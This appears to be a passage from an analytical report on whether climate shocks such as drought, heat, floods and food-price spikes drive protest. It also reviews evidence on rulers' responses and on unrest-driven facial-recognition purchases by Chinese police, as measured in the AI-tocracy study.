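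Poverty is only part of the explanation. *Global food prices, regime type, and urban unrest in the developing world* (Hendrix and Haggard, 2015) showed this by comparing political systems. An earlier version of the analysis, in Hendrix's 2013 brief, covered protests and riots in 55 African and Asian cities from 1960 to 2006. Higher world food prices went with more urban unrest in democracies but not in autocracies. *In Food Riots, Researchers Find a Divide Between Democracies and Autocracies* (Hendrix, 2015) reports that the published version found a weaker effect in hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule.

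Food prices have a small effect on the number of protests. Between 2003 and 2008 the United Nations food price index rose by almost 100 points, the largest five-year rise since the 1970s. Hendrix estimates that an increase of that size adds 0.26 protests per city per year, or about one more protest in each city every four years. He also cites an IPCC forecast, made with medium confidence, that food prices may rise by as much as 84 per cent by 2050. That is less than the rise before the 2008 crisis, when prices roughly doubled, so by this estimate even the worst case adds only about a quarter of a protest per city per year. However, the average may include a few very large protests, which are the ones that frighten governments.

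Hendrix gives two reasons for the difference between political systems. First, autocrats mainly fear people in the capital, so they keep food cheap there at farmers' expense, whereas democratic leaders in poor countries need rural votes. In the 2007–08 food crisis, a highly authoritarian government like Syria's was almost three times as likely to use price controls and subsidies as a fairly democratic one like South Africa's, and more than twice as likely to ban food exports. Second, protest is more dangerous in an autocracy. Nobody demonstrated in Pyongyang during the North Korean famine of the 1990s, while in India trade unions protest over small price rises.

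Censorship is a third possible reason, since an autocracy will appear to have no bread riots if its newspapers leave them out. Hendrix's evidence on subsidies makes it unlikely that censorship explains the whole gap, but nobody can tell how much it explains.

Bread subsidies also become more expensive for governments just when people need them most. Egypt's food subsidies cost 1.4 per cent of national income in 2002 and more than 8 per cent in 2011, the year Mubarak fell. Subsidies may therefore have failed very badly in a few cases, even though there is no steady link between food prices and protest in autocracies.

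Several researchers doubt that high food prices alone cause much unrest. In *Hungry or Hungry for Change*, Newman collected data on food riots and protests from 2005 to 2015 and noted that many countries with steep price rises had no unrest, including some with well-known risk factors for conflict. The 2012 paper *Public Policy, Price Shocks, and Civil War in Developing Countries* found that unrest in poor and middle-income countries tends to precede policies that shift prices in favour of city dwellers. Past protests can therefore lower today's prices, so a simple comparison of prices and protests will understate how much people resent expensive food.

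### Too little rain and too much

*Climate change, rainfall, and social conflict in Africa* (Hendrix and Salehyan, 2012) is the best-known study of rainfall and unrest. It compares departures from normal rainfall with counts of demonstrations, riots, strikes, communal fighting and attacks on the state. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Africa*, conflict of all kinds was 30 per cent more likely when rainfall was one standard deviation below normal and 50 per cent more likely at two. The increases were larger in wet years, at 45 per cent for one standard deviation above normal and 116 per cent for two.

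The kind of event matters more for surveillance. Violence was more common in very wet years, while protests and strikes were more common in dry ones. If face recognition helps mainly against crowds in towns, drought is the rainfall shock most likely to create demand for it.

The percentages are probably too high, because they come from a single early study, and early estimates for group conflict shrank by more than three quarters as data accumulated. They also combine protests with armed attacks, so the rise in protests alone could be smaller or larger than 30 per cent.

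Later work looks at smaller areas. Popular Science's *Water shortages amplify the potential for violence* describes a 2017 study by Almer and colleagues of riots and drought in 43 sub-Saharan countries. They too concluded that unusually dry weather raises the risk of riots, by increasing competition for water. They argued that earlier researchers had missed this link because national yearly averages blur it. Riots are local and short, and a country's average rainfall is a poor guide to whether one town's wells are dry.

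Drought often passes without protest. *Pathways to water conflict during drought in the MENA region* (2021) compares 34 cases of drought in the Middle East and North Africa, of which 17 led to a conflict over water, usually with little or no violence. It uses qualitative comparative analysis to identify combinations of conditions present in the cases with conflict and absent in the others. Long-standing social grievances mattered, together with a trigger such as a cut in the water supply. This method can describe the 34 cases well, but it can't estimate how much more likely protest becomes when the water supply fails.

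Food and water shortages may also reinforce each other. Koubi describes a study by Koren and colleagues (2021) that used software to sort English and Swahili tweets from Kenyan cities by whether they mentioned food or water shortages. The study found that the two shortages together drove protest, but neither did so separately. People who complain online may also be those who organise online, so some of the link could reflect who uses Twitter. The method is close to what a security agency would buy to spot unrest early.

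Floods and storms have a less regular effect. Jansesberger (2024) collected data on protests in 19 large Indian cities from 2000 to 2019. She matched observations with a destructive weather event to similar ones without one, then compared protests against the government. The events led to protests when an election was approaching, a time when opposition politicians have a reason to organise and residents expect someone to listen. The findings now appear in a journal article, *Storms, floods, landslides and elections in India's growing metropolises* (2026). They suggest that floods give people a grievance, but that someone has to organise them before they protest.

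### Heat and power cuts

Heat affects people within hours, even when harvests don't fail. Aboyadana and Alfano divided Africa into 2,757 squares about 110 kilometres wide and followed them month by month. They measured felt temperature, which combines air temperature with humidity, wind and sunshine. In an average month, about 5 per cent of squares had a protest or riot, and an additional degree of felt temperature raised that share by 0.3 percentage points.

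That is a rise of about 6 per cent. If the whole continent were a degree hotter than normal for a month, about 146 squares would have a protest or riot instead of 138. Where monthly temperatures typically differ from normal by half a degree, the effect per standard deviation would be 3 per cent, close to the latest pooled estimate for group conflict. The effect was stronger in poor and ethnically diverse areas.

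Several results suggest that the immediate effect of heat doesn't depend on farming. Heat in the three months before or after made no difference, the growing season didn't matter, and humidity, which bothers people far more than crops, had the strongest effect. Higher temperatures in the previous year's growing season had a separate effect of similar size, so heat seems to act first through people's mood and later through the harvest.

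The effect of heat on political attitudes passes quickly. Aboyadana and Alfano also matched a survey of about 50,000 Africans in 33 countries to the weather on the day of each interview. An additional degree raised mistrust of the government by almost one percentage point, and in poor countries it raised the share of people intending to protest by 0.8 points. The weather one or two days earlier had no effect. A hot day may turn a gathering into a riot, but it is unlikely to sustain a movement that makes a government rethink its policing.

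A study of African and Asian cities, which its author summarised for Climate Diplomacy, also found more unrest in hot weather. The author stresses that economic, political and cultural conflicts bring people onto the streets, and that heat alone does not trigger the unrest.

Robertson and colleagues studied long-run warming, which is closer to climate stress. They compared 433 American congressional districts over 540 months, measuring warming as the difference between a district's average temperature over the previous 20 years and its average for 1895 to 1914. They modeled whether a district had any protests in a month and, if it did, how many. Warming made no clear difference to whether there was a protest. In months with at least one, each degree of warming was associated with about three more events, against an average of about five.

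The estimate is large but very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from just below zero to 6.6. Typical differences in warming were also only about half a degree after allowing for lasting differences between districts. Averages over five to ten years gave firmer results. Warming was associated with fewer months that had any protest, but more events in the months that did. Some duplicate news reports may remain after cleaning, so part of the increase in events could reflect heavier coverage of the same protests. The study is still valuable because few others have measured how protest changes with slow warming.

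Power cuts have a much more obvious effect. In South Africa, power and water failures were behind every protest over public services recorded by the monitoring company Municipal IQ in April 2023, during rolling blackouts, but only 24 per cent in May 2024, after the blackouts had eased dramatically (Daily Maverick, 2024). These are shares, so they don't show how many protests the blackouts added. Polity's *Power-crisis anger sets South Africa on path for record protests* (2023) reported 122 protests in the first half of 2023, a pace slightly above that of 2018, when there were a record 237.

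South Africa's blackouts had little to do with the weather, so they are weak evidence that climate stress causes protest. UNU-WIDER's *Watts happening to work* attributes them to breakdowns at the national utility, which has old coal plants, and ultimately to poor planning, lack of money and corruption. In June 2025, Daily Maverick's *Protests flare across Soweto as residents complain of repeated electricity outages* described further protests over cuts that followed cable theft and damaged equipment. A heatwave that overloaded a weak grid would plausibly have the same effect, and people would again have a utility and a government to blame. But the South African evidence links protest to failing services, and research still needs to show how many of those failures climate causes.

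### Displacement to the cities

*A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues, April 2026) examined 20 statistical studies and found "no general effect" of climate-related migration on conflict in either direction. Many writers do expect unrest when drought or flood drives families to a city, where they compete for work and housing.

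Migration can still matter, since effects in different places can cancel out in an overall finding. Merschroth and colleagues found that people who move to adapt to climate stress can, under certain social and political conditions, raise the risk of unrest where they arrive, while their departure can lower the risk of armed conflict at home by relieving pressure there. Displacement by floods and storms can also raise unrest in developing countries. But research on displacement has looked only at the places where people arrive, so nobody knows whether displacement reduces unrest in the places they leave.

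Petrova (2021), in *Natural hazards, internal migration and protests in Bangladesh*, combined household records of hazards and moves from 2010 to 2015 with ACLED's protest counts. Flood migration did not increase protests in the districts that received the migrants, even though floods are frequent in Bangladesh and its cities are crowded. By contrast, Koubi cites Bhavnani and Lacina (2015), who found that in India migration after environmental shocks raised rioting where the local population was not politically aligned with the central government. A plausible reason is that these places get less help from it in coping with newcomers.

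Koubi and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental migrants and social movement participation*, found that migrants in Kenya who had lived through both sudden and gradual disasters, such as floods and droughts, were more likely than other migrants to join movements for migrants' rights. Some of these movements' protests could turn violent. Because the finding compares migrants with each other, it can be true even if the total number of protests stays the same, as Petrova's results suggest it did in Bangladesh.

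Protesters may also be residents of the places that migrants move to. When drought drove farming families off the American plains during the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, residents of the places they reached protested that the migrants were taking jobs, lowering wages and overloading relief programs, according to research that Koubi cites. Such protesters are likely to want the state to monitor the newcomers. A government that buys surveillance in response may be trying to satisfy the protesters, without fearing them.

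### When people stay at home

Protest takes time, money and physical strength, and a climate shock can use up all three. A family that spends its days queuing for water has little time to march. Robertson and colleagues suggest this is one reason warming was associated with fewer months of protest in their five- to ten-year averages. Heat also directly makes protesting harder. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Makes Protests Harder* describes a 75-year-old at a 2025 demonstration in El Paso, Texas, where concrete and asphalt made the heat worse.

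Disaster victims face further obstacles to protest. Jansesberger, in *Speaking Out Against Climate Disaster Injustices*, notes that people in India may fear reprisals and that flooded villages are often too remote for a protest to attract attention. Sociologists have long observed that neighbours who have just rescued one another may also feel less hostile to authority for a while, though none of the protest studies here measures this.

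Effective relief gives people less to protest about. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics blog, reports that voters in areas hit by Germany's 2021 floods rewarded incumbents who promised money for rebuilding. This evidence concerns votes in a rich democracy, so it supports the argument only indirectly. Repression can also reduce protest. Jansesberger and Spilker (2024), in *Silencing dissent in the wake of catastrophe*, found that autocracies in Africa and Latin America tend to crack down after storms and floods before anyone has protested. A low protest count after a disaster can therefore mean that people were content, exhausted or afraid.

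### Where the link is strongest

Food prices in poor democracies have the best-supported link to protest. Researchers have several decades of data, a plausible instrumental variable and a good explanation of why the link differs in autocracies. Drought and water shortage in sub-Saharan Africa come next, particularly where the state supplies water badly. Heat has a small, brief but measurable effect in the same region. Floods seem to matter mainly near elections, and migration has the weakest support. Power cuts would rank high if researchers could show that climate causes them.

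Some of the countries in these studies also buy AI surveillance. India has elections, politically sensitive food prices and a Delhi police force that plans to build a network of face recognition cameras. Kenya has water shortages and Huawei cameras in Nairobi. If climate-driven protest is raising purchases anywhere, it is most likely doing so in countries like these. But the most detailed purchasing records come from China, where censorship makes protest hard to count and none of these studies measured the effect of a drought or a food price rise on protest.

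## Relief, concession or repression: how rulers respond to climate shocks

Rulers respond to protests by buying surveillance cameras only if they prefer that to providing relief, making reforms or sending soldiers. Economists have a well-developed theory of this choice, and several have tested it with data on droughts and storms. They measured democracy and human rights, not equipment purchases, so their results show whether rulers tend to loosen or tighten control after a shock but not which tools they use.

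### Why a ruler would ever share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out the best-known theory in 2001. According to *The Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Aidt and Leon, 2014), its premise is that rulers don't want to share power because they would lose control over policy. They do so only when the opposition poses a threat they take seriously. In a normal year it usually doesn't, because people who rebel give up earnings. In a drought or recession they have less to lose, and for a while they can credibly threaten to overthrow the government. This period is known as a "window of opportunity".

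The ruler can try to prevent a revolt by giving relief. Suppose citizens would gain 50 from a successful revolt, and the ruler can give them at most 30 during the drought. The ruler could promise the other 20 for next year. But if the rains have returned by then, people will be back in their fields and the ruler will have no reason to pay. Citizens can foresee this, so they reject the promise. They may instead accept a new constitution or a contested election, which is harder to take back than a food subsidy.

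Relief is enough when the threat of revolt is small. When the threat is large, rulers either share power or crush the revolt, whichever they expect to harm them less. Aidt and Leon note that rulers usually prefer repression or a change of policy to giving up power. Rulers have reversed many reforms once the danger passed, but a reform can still defuse a revolt if people expect it to last.

Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, explain why lasting hardship differs from the temporary shocks discussed above. If people stay poor, they can threaten to revolt next year as well, so the ruler has to keep providing relief. That makes the promise of relief believable without a new constitution to guarantee it. By this logic, a single terrible drought is more likely to bring democratic reform than decades of climate stress. A ruler who expects trouble every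 few years also has more reason to buy equipment that lasts.

### More threat, less money

A climate shock makes monitoring more valuable to a ruler but also cuts the revenue that would pay for it. *Assessing the risk of pre-existing grievances in non-democracies* (Pfaff, 2019) describes how a disaster leaves more people needing help, which makes their support more expensive, while the government has less to spend. Repression is then often the cheaper way to stay in office. But the disaster may also have wrecked roads and communications and diverted officers to rescue work, which makes monitoring harder.

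An example with invented numbers shows how the same drought can raise or lower the amount of monitoring a ruler buys. A ruler values another year in office at $1,000 million. The country has a capital and four smaller cities. In a normal year, the chance that an uprising removes the ruler is 2 per cent in the capital and 0.5 per cent in each smaller city. Camera monitoring costs $4 million a year per city and halves that city's risk. The reduction is worth $10 million to the ruler in the capital, where it is one percentage point, but only $2.5 million in a smaller city, where it is a quarter of a point. The ruler therefore monitors only the capital, at a cost of $4 million.

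Now a drought doubles every risk. Monitoring is worth $20 million in the capital and $5 million in each smaller city, so the ruler wants it in all five cities, and spending rises from $4 million to $20 million.

This assumes that the ruler has the money. Suppose the government collects $200 million a year and has to spend $170 million of it on wages and debts, which normally leaves $30 million. If the drought cuts revenue by 14 per cent, only $2 million is left, which won't pay for monitoring even in the capital. Spending on monitoring falls from $4 million to nothing in the year when the ruler most wants the cameras. A real ruler might borrow, and the cheap loans that come with many Chinese systems would help.

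### What cheaper AI changes

Software that automatically searches footage replaces officers who would otherwise watch screens, so it lowers the cost of monitoring a city. The table shows how many of the five cities the ruler monitors at different costs, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Yearly cost per city | Normal year | Drought, revenue unchanged | Drought, revenue down 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
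| $6 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $4 million | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| $2 million | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At $6 million, the drought isn't enough to make monitoring worthwhile in the smaller cities. At $4 million, it leads the ruler to monitor four more cities. At $2 million, it adds none, because the ruler already monitors every city in a normal year. Climate stress therefore increases monitoring most at middling prices, and its effect could shrink as AI gets cheaper and rulers monitor more cities even in normal years. Low prices also let a ruler who has lost revenue keep monitoring at least the capital.

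Cheaper monitoring can also tip the choice between reform and force. Suppose a drought brings a country close to revolt. Sharing power would cost the ruler the equivalent of $300 million and crushing the revolt would cost $400 million, so the ruler reforms. If AI helps police find the organisers early and cuts the cost of force to $250 million, the ruler responds to the same drought with repression.

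Better information could make rulers either more or less willing to concede. Aidt and Leon argue that nobody can be sure how serious a threat is, so rulers treat riots as clues. A government that read its citizens' messages might learn that a frightening riot had little support and concede nothing, or that a small one had a lot of support and concede quickly.

*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repression that punishes a protest after it happens from repression that prevents it, for instance by blocking a square. In its model, prevention makes protest less predictable. A plausible reason is that police stop the marches they foresee, so those that still take place are mostly surprises. AI surveillance can serve either purpose. Face recognition helps police arrest marchers afterwards, while software that reads posts may help them stop a march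 from forming. The model doesn't include climate shocks, but it suggests that a government that relies on prevention may want even better warning.

### Drought and democratic reform in Africa

The most direct tests of the theory come from sub-Saharan Africa, where a dry year hurts the whole economy because so many people farm. Brückner and Ciccone compared the region's countries from 1980 to 2004 using fixed effects. They measured democracy with the Polity score, which political scientists assign on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

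Brückner and Ciccone found that when a country had 10 per cent less rain, its income per head fell by 0.79 per cent that year, and its Polity score, a measure of democracy, rose by 0.146 points over the following year. Using rainfall as an instrument for income, they estimated that an income loss of 1 per cent raised the score by 0.18 points and an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy by 1.3 percentage points, against an average of 3.6 per cent a year. Madagascar, for example, moved to free elections after a severe drought in 1990.

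The effect was clear only in countries with large farm sectors, where rain also affected income most. This fits the idea that drought leads to reform by making people poorer. But the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 per cent range for the effect of 10 per cent less rain runs from almost nothing to about 0.29 points. The result also depends on how rainfall is measured. When Brückner and Ciccone used the change in rain since the previous year, the direction of the effect varied with the measure of democracy. They reply that the theory concerns how bad this year is compared with what people expect in future, which last year's rain doesn't show. That is a fair answer, but it means the evidence for reform after drought relies on one way of measuring rainfall.

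They also checked whether rainfall changed government spending or military spending and found no significant effect on either, although the military data were thin. This is the closest thing to a test of the revenue effect, and it gives that effect little support. The reason may be that, by their estimate, even a year with half the usual rain would cut income by only about 5 per cent. If revenue fell by as much in the invented country, the ruler would still have about $19 million, enough to monitor four of the five cities at $4 million each. The loss of revenue is therefore likely to stop purchases only where the budget was already very tight, or after a far worse disaster.

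Aidt and Leon studied whether riots lead to reform, the step that matters more for surveillance. They covered 41 sub-Saharan countries from 1990 to 2007 and counted a year as a drought if it was among the driest fifth for that country. They used drought as an instrument for riots, measured as the total number of days riots lasted. A drought raised the number of riot days by roughly 46 per cent. Through those riots, it raised by 16.7 percentage points the chance that a change of political system would begin, from an average of 5.7 per cent.

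Of the 43 changes, 36 were towards democracy. Aidt and Leon read case histories of each one and found that 28 involved concessions by the government. The results hardly changed when they counted only these, which supports the theory's claim that rulers give way because riots frighten them. Riots still mattered in most of their tests when they held economic growth constant, so official income figures may miss part of the pressure that drought creates.

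The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe. If a drought comes about one year in five and adds 16.7 points, droughts add an average of about 3.3 points a year, which would account for nearly 60 per cent of all political changes in the region. The simple correlation between riots and political change is also about thirty times smaller than the instrumental estimate. Drought is a weak instrument, meaning it predicts riots only loosely. Aidt and Leon used significance tests designed for weak instruments, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

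Even a real concession may not weaken a ruler much. In Togo, after months of strikes and street violence in 1991, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma allowed opposition parties and agreed to a national conference on democracy. He blocked an attempt at the conference to strip him of power but agreed to hold a presidential election. The opposition boycotted the election because it feared fraud, and Eyadéma won with 96 per cent of the vote.

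Both African studies also end before face recognition became cheap. Rulers in those years weighed reform against repression by soldiers and informers. If AI has lowered the cost of repression since then, a similar drought would lead to fewer concessions now.

### Storms and the trade of relief for power

Storms seem to have the opposite effect on small islands. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) compared island countries from 1950 to 2020, leaving out the very largest and smallest. Islands suit this comparison because a storm often crosses most of the territory, and because some islands, such as Singapore and Iceland, had no major storms. In the year after a major storm, a country's Polity democracy score was 0.69 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 3.5 per cent of the scale. The average fall was 4.25 per cent when storms were measured by wind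 speed, air pressure and path length.

Their explanation is a two-step game. The government first decides whether to provide relief and whether to rule more harshly, and then citizens decide whether to revolt. Citizens who get no help have good reason to revolt, while those who do get help don't want to lose it. The government anticipates this and provides relief. It also becomes more repressive, because an autocracy can put down looting or revolt more easily and citizens who depend on relief will put up with harsher rule. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, relief and repression are alternatives, whereas here relief helps the government repress.

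Rafael Trujillo's rule in the Dominican Republic is their best historical case. A hurricane killed 2,000 people in Santo Domingo less than a month after he became president in 1930. Trujillo moved quickly to help the survivors, but he also imposed martial law, which lasted until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

The statistics support parts of this account. Islands received more disaster aid in storm years, and Freedom House's ratings of political rights worsened after storms. Coups and elections didn't become more common, so neither explains the fall in democracy. A test that shifted the storm dates by ten years found no effect, as expected if the storms themselves caused the decline.

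There are some reasons for doubt. Rahman and colleagues argue that storms reduce democracy by weakening political rights, but ratings of political rights and of democracy measure much the same thing, so they would be expected to move together. Island countries also had an average score of about 4.7 both in storm years and in years without storms. The fall appears only after the statistical model removes each country's own trend, so the result depends heavily on getting those trends right. Storms had no clear effect in coastal or landlocked countries, which Rahman and colleagues expected because a storm rarely affects the whole of a large country. The result is therefore little help in predicting how a typhoon would affect politics in China or India.

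Democracy scores change slowly and can miss what the police do, so Wood and Wright (2016), in *Responding to Catastrophe*, looked at state abuses of physical integrity rights, such as torture and political killings. They found that repression rose after sudden natural disasters in data covering many countries from 1977 to 2009. They argue that disasters give people more grievances while weakening the state's control, so the authorities crack down before opponents can take advantage.

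Pfaff studied up to 871 disasters in as many as 112 non-democracies between 1976 and 2013. Her results suggest that disasters made an increase in repression more likely only where people had already been protesting or where economic inequality had recently grown. She also points to research by Gutmann and Voigt, who found that respect for human rights was often already declining before the disaster struck. A simple before-and-after comparison would make that decline look like an effect of the disaster.

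A government that has just faced protests is likely to be considering surveillance cameras already, so a flood may only bring the purchase forward. Jansesberger and Spilker found that autocracies step up preventive repression after storms and floods, but they found no similar rise in repression of protests already under way. Preventive repression requires information about who might organise a march, which AI surveillance is meant to supply. Only the Chinese purchasing records show whether rulers pay for it.

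Governments can also repress with tools they already have. When farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra protested against a weak response to drought, the authorities arrested protest leaders and restricted internet access, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict.

The effect of foreign aid is disputed. Wood and Wright found that aid arriving soon after a disaster limited the rise in repression, especially in more democratic countries. Rahman and colleagues found that disaster aid to islands was associated with weaker political rights, while ordinary development aid was associated with stronger ones. Both findings could be right, since a ruler who can afford relief may have less need for torture and more freedom to ignore parliament. Donors also choose where to send aid, so neither study can fully separate the effect of the money from the reasons for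 sending it.

Who controls relief may matter as much as how much there is. The International Institute of Social Studies (2021) reported that legal restrictions, bureaucracy and fear hampered local and international aid groups responding to disasters in Ethiopia, Myanmar and Zimbabwe. Foreign agencies largely accepted rules that favoured the state. A government that controls access to aid can also decide what recipients have to reveal about themselves.

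### Why droughts and storms seem to push opposite ways

Part of the contrast may come from where the studies were done. The drought studies cover African countries with many farmers, mostly during a period when the region was becoming more democratic anyway. The storm study covers islands that were on average fairly democratic and so had more democracy to lose. Nobody seems to have run the same test on droughts and storms in the same countries, so the contrast could reflect differences between Africa and the islands more than the type of weather.

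There are also good reasons to expect a real difference between storms and droughts, the first of which is money. A storm attracts disaster aid within the year, which can help pay for relief and free the government's own funds for other things, while a drought is more likely to leave the ruler short. Grossman (2024) argues that leaders think about how an appeal for help will look to powerful donors. Because a drought develops slowly, asking for aid suggests that the state failed to prevent the suffering, whereas asking after a sudden disaster that nobody could have stopped looks competent. Leaders therefore have a reason to hide droughts, and those who do go without some of the aid.

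Grossman's argument is about donors, but the same difference could affect how citizens see their government. People can blame a ruler for empty grain stores after months without rain, but not for a hurricane. In Niger, a drought that peaked in 1973 led to riots when evidence emerged that President Hamani Diori and members of his administration had enriched themselves with diverted food aid. He lost power the following year.

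A storm also gives a ruler an excuse for emergency powers. Soldiers and curfews seem reasonable when bodies must be recovered and shops guarded, and people who have lost their homes depend on whoever provides shelter. Rahman and colleagues found some support for this. Across all countries pooled, democracy fell more where storms had made a larger share of the population homeless, but the share killed made no clear difference. Drought usually develops too slowly to justify a curfew, and it leaves the roads open. Brückner and Ciccone mention evidence that drought leads rural families to send young men to the cities, where it may be easier for them to organise.

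On small islands, storms and floods raise more concern about surveillance than drought does, although the evidence linking drought to protest is stronger. After a storm, the ruler may have money, emergency powers and a population that has to register for help. After a drought, the ruler faces more anger with fewer resources, and rulers in that position have sometimes made concessions, at least in Africa.

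Authoritarian rule can in turn make climate stress worse. Autocracies tend to spend more on private benefits for a small elite, as Pfaff notes, and less on the public protection that would limit the damage from the next shock.

### Do reminders of climate change make people more authoritarian?

Voters can also push a government towards tighter control. If climate change frightens people into wanting a strong leader, elected politicians might buy surveillance systems because the public approves, even when there are no protests to suppress. Psychologists have tested whether climate change has this effect on people, in experiments conducted mostly in Europe and North America.

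In a 2012 experiment by Immo Fritsche and colleagues, half of a group of German and British university students read about threats from climate change, such as worsening heat and wildfires. The other half read neutral facts about their country's weather, forests and economy. Those who had read about the threats then gave lower ratings to groups such as terrorists, drug addicts and breeders of attack dogs, according to the climate news site Grist. The students were assigned their reading at random, so the reading probably caused the difference.

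Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen (2024) list earlier experiments in which just reminding people of climate change increased authoritarianism, racism or conformity to their own group's norms. In a survey of about 1,700 white Britons described by Grist, threatening information made people feel more negatively about Muslims and Pakistanis, but only if they doubted that Britain would tackle climate change.

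The effects are small, and researchers have not replicated them consistently. Reminders of climate change shifted opinions in some groups but not others, and the results varied between samples. People's existing views may explain some of the inconsistency. In later survey experiments, climate threat increased authoritarian attitudes among people who already leaned that way, while others became angrier and more willing to act on climate change. The average effect across both groups could easily be close to zero.

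A lower rating for drug addicts is also weak evidence of support for a network of face recognition cameras. None of these experiments asked people to choose between surveillance and anything else, and they measured attitudes straight after the reading, not years later at an election. A real disaster might have a stronger effect than a page of text. Rodrigo Duterte, then a mayor in the Philippines, took relief workers and cash to the areas hit by Typhoon Yolanda in 2013 and announced that he had told security forces to shoot looters. He won the presidency in 2016 and later signed a law that widened powers to arrest suspects without a warrant. But the Philippines already had a long history of dictatorship, and we can't tell from one election how many of his voters had the typhoon in mind.

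## Unrest and facial recognition purchases in China

The best evidence that governments buy surveillance technology because of unrest comes from a single study of China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared news reports of unrest with police contracts for facial recognition and found that purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. It also used weather data to test whether the unrest caused the purchases. The study supports that causal link fairly well, but it provides almost no evidence that weather causes unrest.

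### What the economists counted

The study uses quarterly data on 344 Chinese prefectures, each usually a city and the surrounding countryside. The economists took their unrest counts from GDELT, an automated news database, and found 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020. The events were protests, demands (such as calls for material aid or a new leader) and threats (such as a threatened boycott). On average, protests made up about a quarter of the events and threats almost half, so much of the unrest counted may have involved no crowd.

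To measure purchases, they collected 2,997,105 government contracts, signed between 2013 and 2019, from a database that China's Ministry of Finance maintains. They identified the facial recognition contracts by listing 7,837 Chinese firms that make the technology and picking out the contracts those firms had won. Public security bodies had signed 28,023 of these. These bodies include local police, border units, the offices responsible for "stability maintenance" and some smart-city departments. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

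The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial and central governments. This omission matters most in Xinjiang, where the provincial government issues almost 40 per cent of the public security AI contracts. Some of the remaining contracts may have little to do with protest, since a smart-city department may be buying mainly to manage traffic.

### From unrest to contracts

The regression has much the same form as the equation in the climate and conflict studies:

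purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + place + period + local conditions + error

The "place" and "period" terms serve the same purpose as before, and "local conditions" cover the size of the local economy, the population, government revenue and the AI that the police already own. The economists look at purchases one quarter later because officials need time to issue a contract.

The economists found that when a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. The estimate barely changed when they controlled for government revenue, so differences in revenue are unlikely to explain it.

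One standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events in one prefecture in one quarter. The average is only 2.4, and the standard deviation is so large because a few prefectures have far more events than the rest. The matching increase in purchases is about 0.7 of a contract, against an average of 1.7. On these figures, about 27 additional events led to one additional contract.

This conversion is rough because the study's figures are not quite consistent. An average of 2.4 events across its 8,167 observations would mean almost 20,000 events, more than twice the 9,267 given in the text. The article also describes purchases as contracts per person in one place and as the number of contracts in another. These problems don't change the direction of the result, but they make it harder to estimate how many contracts a given protest brings.

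Purchases were only slightly higher than usual just before unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it, and then fell back. Officials therefore seem to have reacted to unrest, with little sign of buying in anticipation. But the economists followed purchases for only three quarters after the unrest, so they can't tell whether the police ended up with more equipment or just bought the same amount sooner.

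Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images that the software searches. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest led to 0.44 standard deviations more cameras, or about 5,500 in a prefecture. In the year after buying more AI, police departments hired about six fewer officers for each standard deviation of AI contracts, against an average of 59, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. The fall in hiring is small and only weakly significant, but it fits the idea that software replaces some of the people who would otherwise patrol.

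### Thunder as an instrument

The economists also used the weather as an instrument for unrest. They started with 18 daily measurements from 260 weather stations, including temperature, rain, fog, hail, thunder, wind and visibility. Trying hundreds of combinations by hand would eventually turn up one that predicted unrest by luck, so they used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises each additional predictor and keeps only those that help noticeably.

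They also let the effect of the weather depend on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. On most days nobody in a given prefecture is ready to protest, whatever the weather, but when people are already protesting in other cities, local weather may affect whether a protest happens in the prefecture too.

The table gives the effect on purchases, in standard deviations, of one standard deviation more unrest, with all the local conditions included.

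| Type of unrest | Simple comparison | Weather as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.205 | 0.348 |
| Protests | 0.158 | 0.265 |
| Demands | 0.121 | 0.258 |
| Threats | 0.202 | 0.181 (could be zero) |

With controls for fewer local conditions, the estimate for all unrest reached 0.377. Beraja and colleagues offer two reasons why the instrument gives larger effects than a simple comparison. News reports measure unrest poorly, and random measurement errors push the simple comparison towards zero. The instrument also relies mostly on prefectures that own little AI, where police may have more reason to buy it.

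Part of the gap is due to chance in the method. The procedure splits the data into ten parts at random, and the estimate depends on the split, which is determined by a number called the seed. The economists used seed 1 for their headline figures, then repeated the analysis with the first 100 seeds and reported the results in a footnote and an appendix. The median estimate was 0.241, and seed 1 gave a higher estimate than 87 per cent of the others. Seed 1 is the most natural choice, so nothing suggests that they picked it for its result. But 0.241 is a better guide than 0.35 or 0.38, and it is close to the 0.20 from the simple comparison.

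### What the weather did by itself

The economists repeated the procedure with weather alone, leaving out unrest elsewhere in China. This test matters more for climate than any of the study's headline results. Using LASSO, they found no weather variable that predicted police purchases, and weather did not strongly predict local unrest either.

The first result reassured the economists, because if storms led police to buy equipment for reasons other than unrest, such as replacing damaged cameras, weather alone should have predicted purchases. Both results count against the argument that a worse climate leads to more surveillance, because that argument needs the weather to create unrest where there would otherwise be little.

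Suppose that on 90 days out of 100 nobody in the country protests, whatever the weather. On the other ten, people are already protesting in several cities, and a certain kind of local weather raises the chance of a protest in one town from 20 to 30 per cent. Averaged over all 100 days, that weather raises the chance by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss. More days of that weather would also do little unless people already had a reason to protest.

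An appendix lists the nine variables that LASSO chose. They are various combinations of thunder, rain, snow, fog, air pressure and visibility, and seven also involve unrest elsewhere. Thunder combined with unrest elsewhere was the most consistent, appearing in eight of the ten random splits. None of the nine includes temperature, although heat is the weather variable with the clearest effect on protest in Africa.

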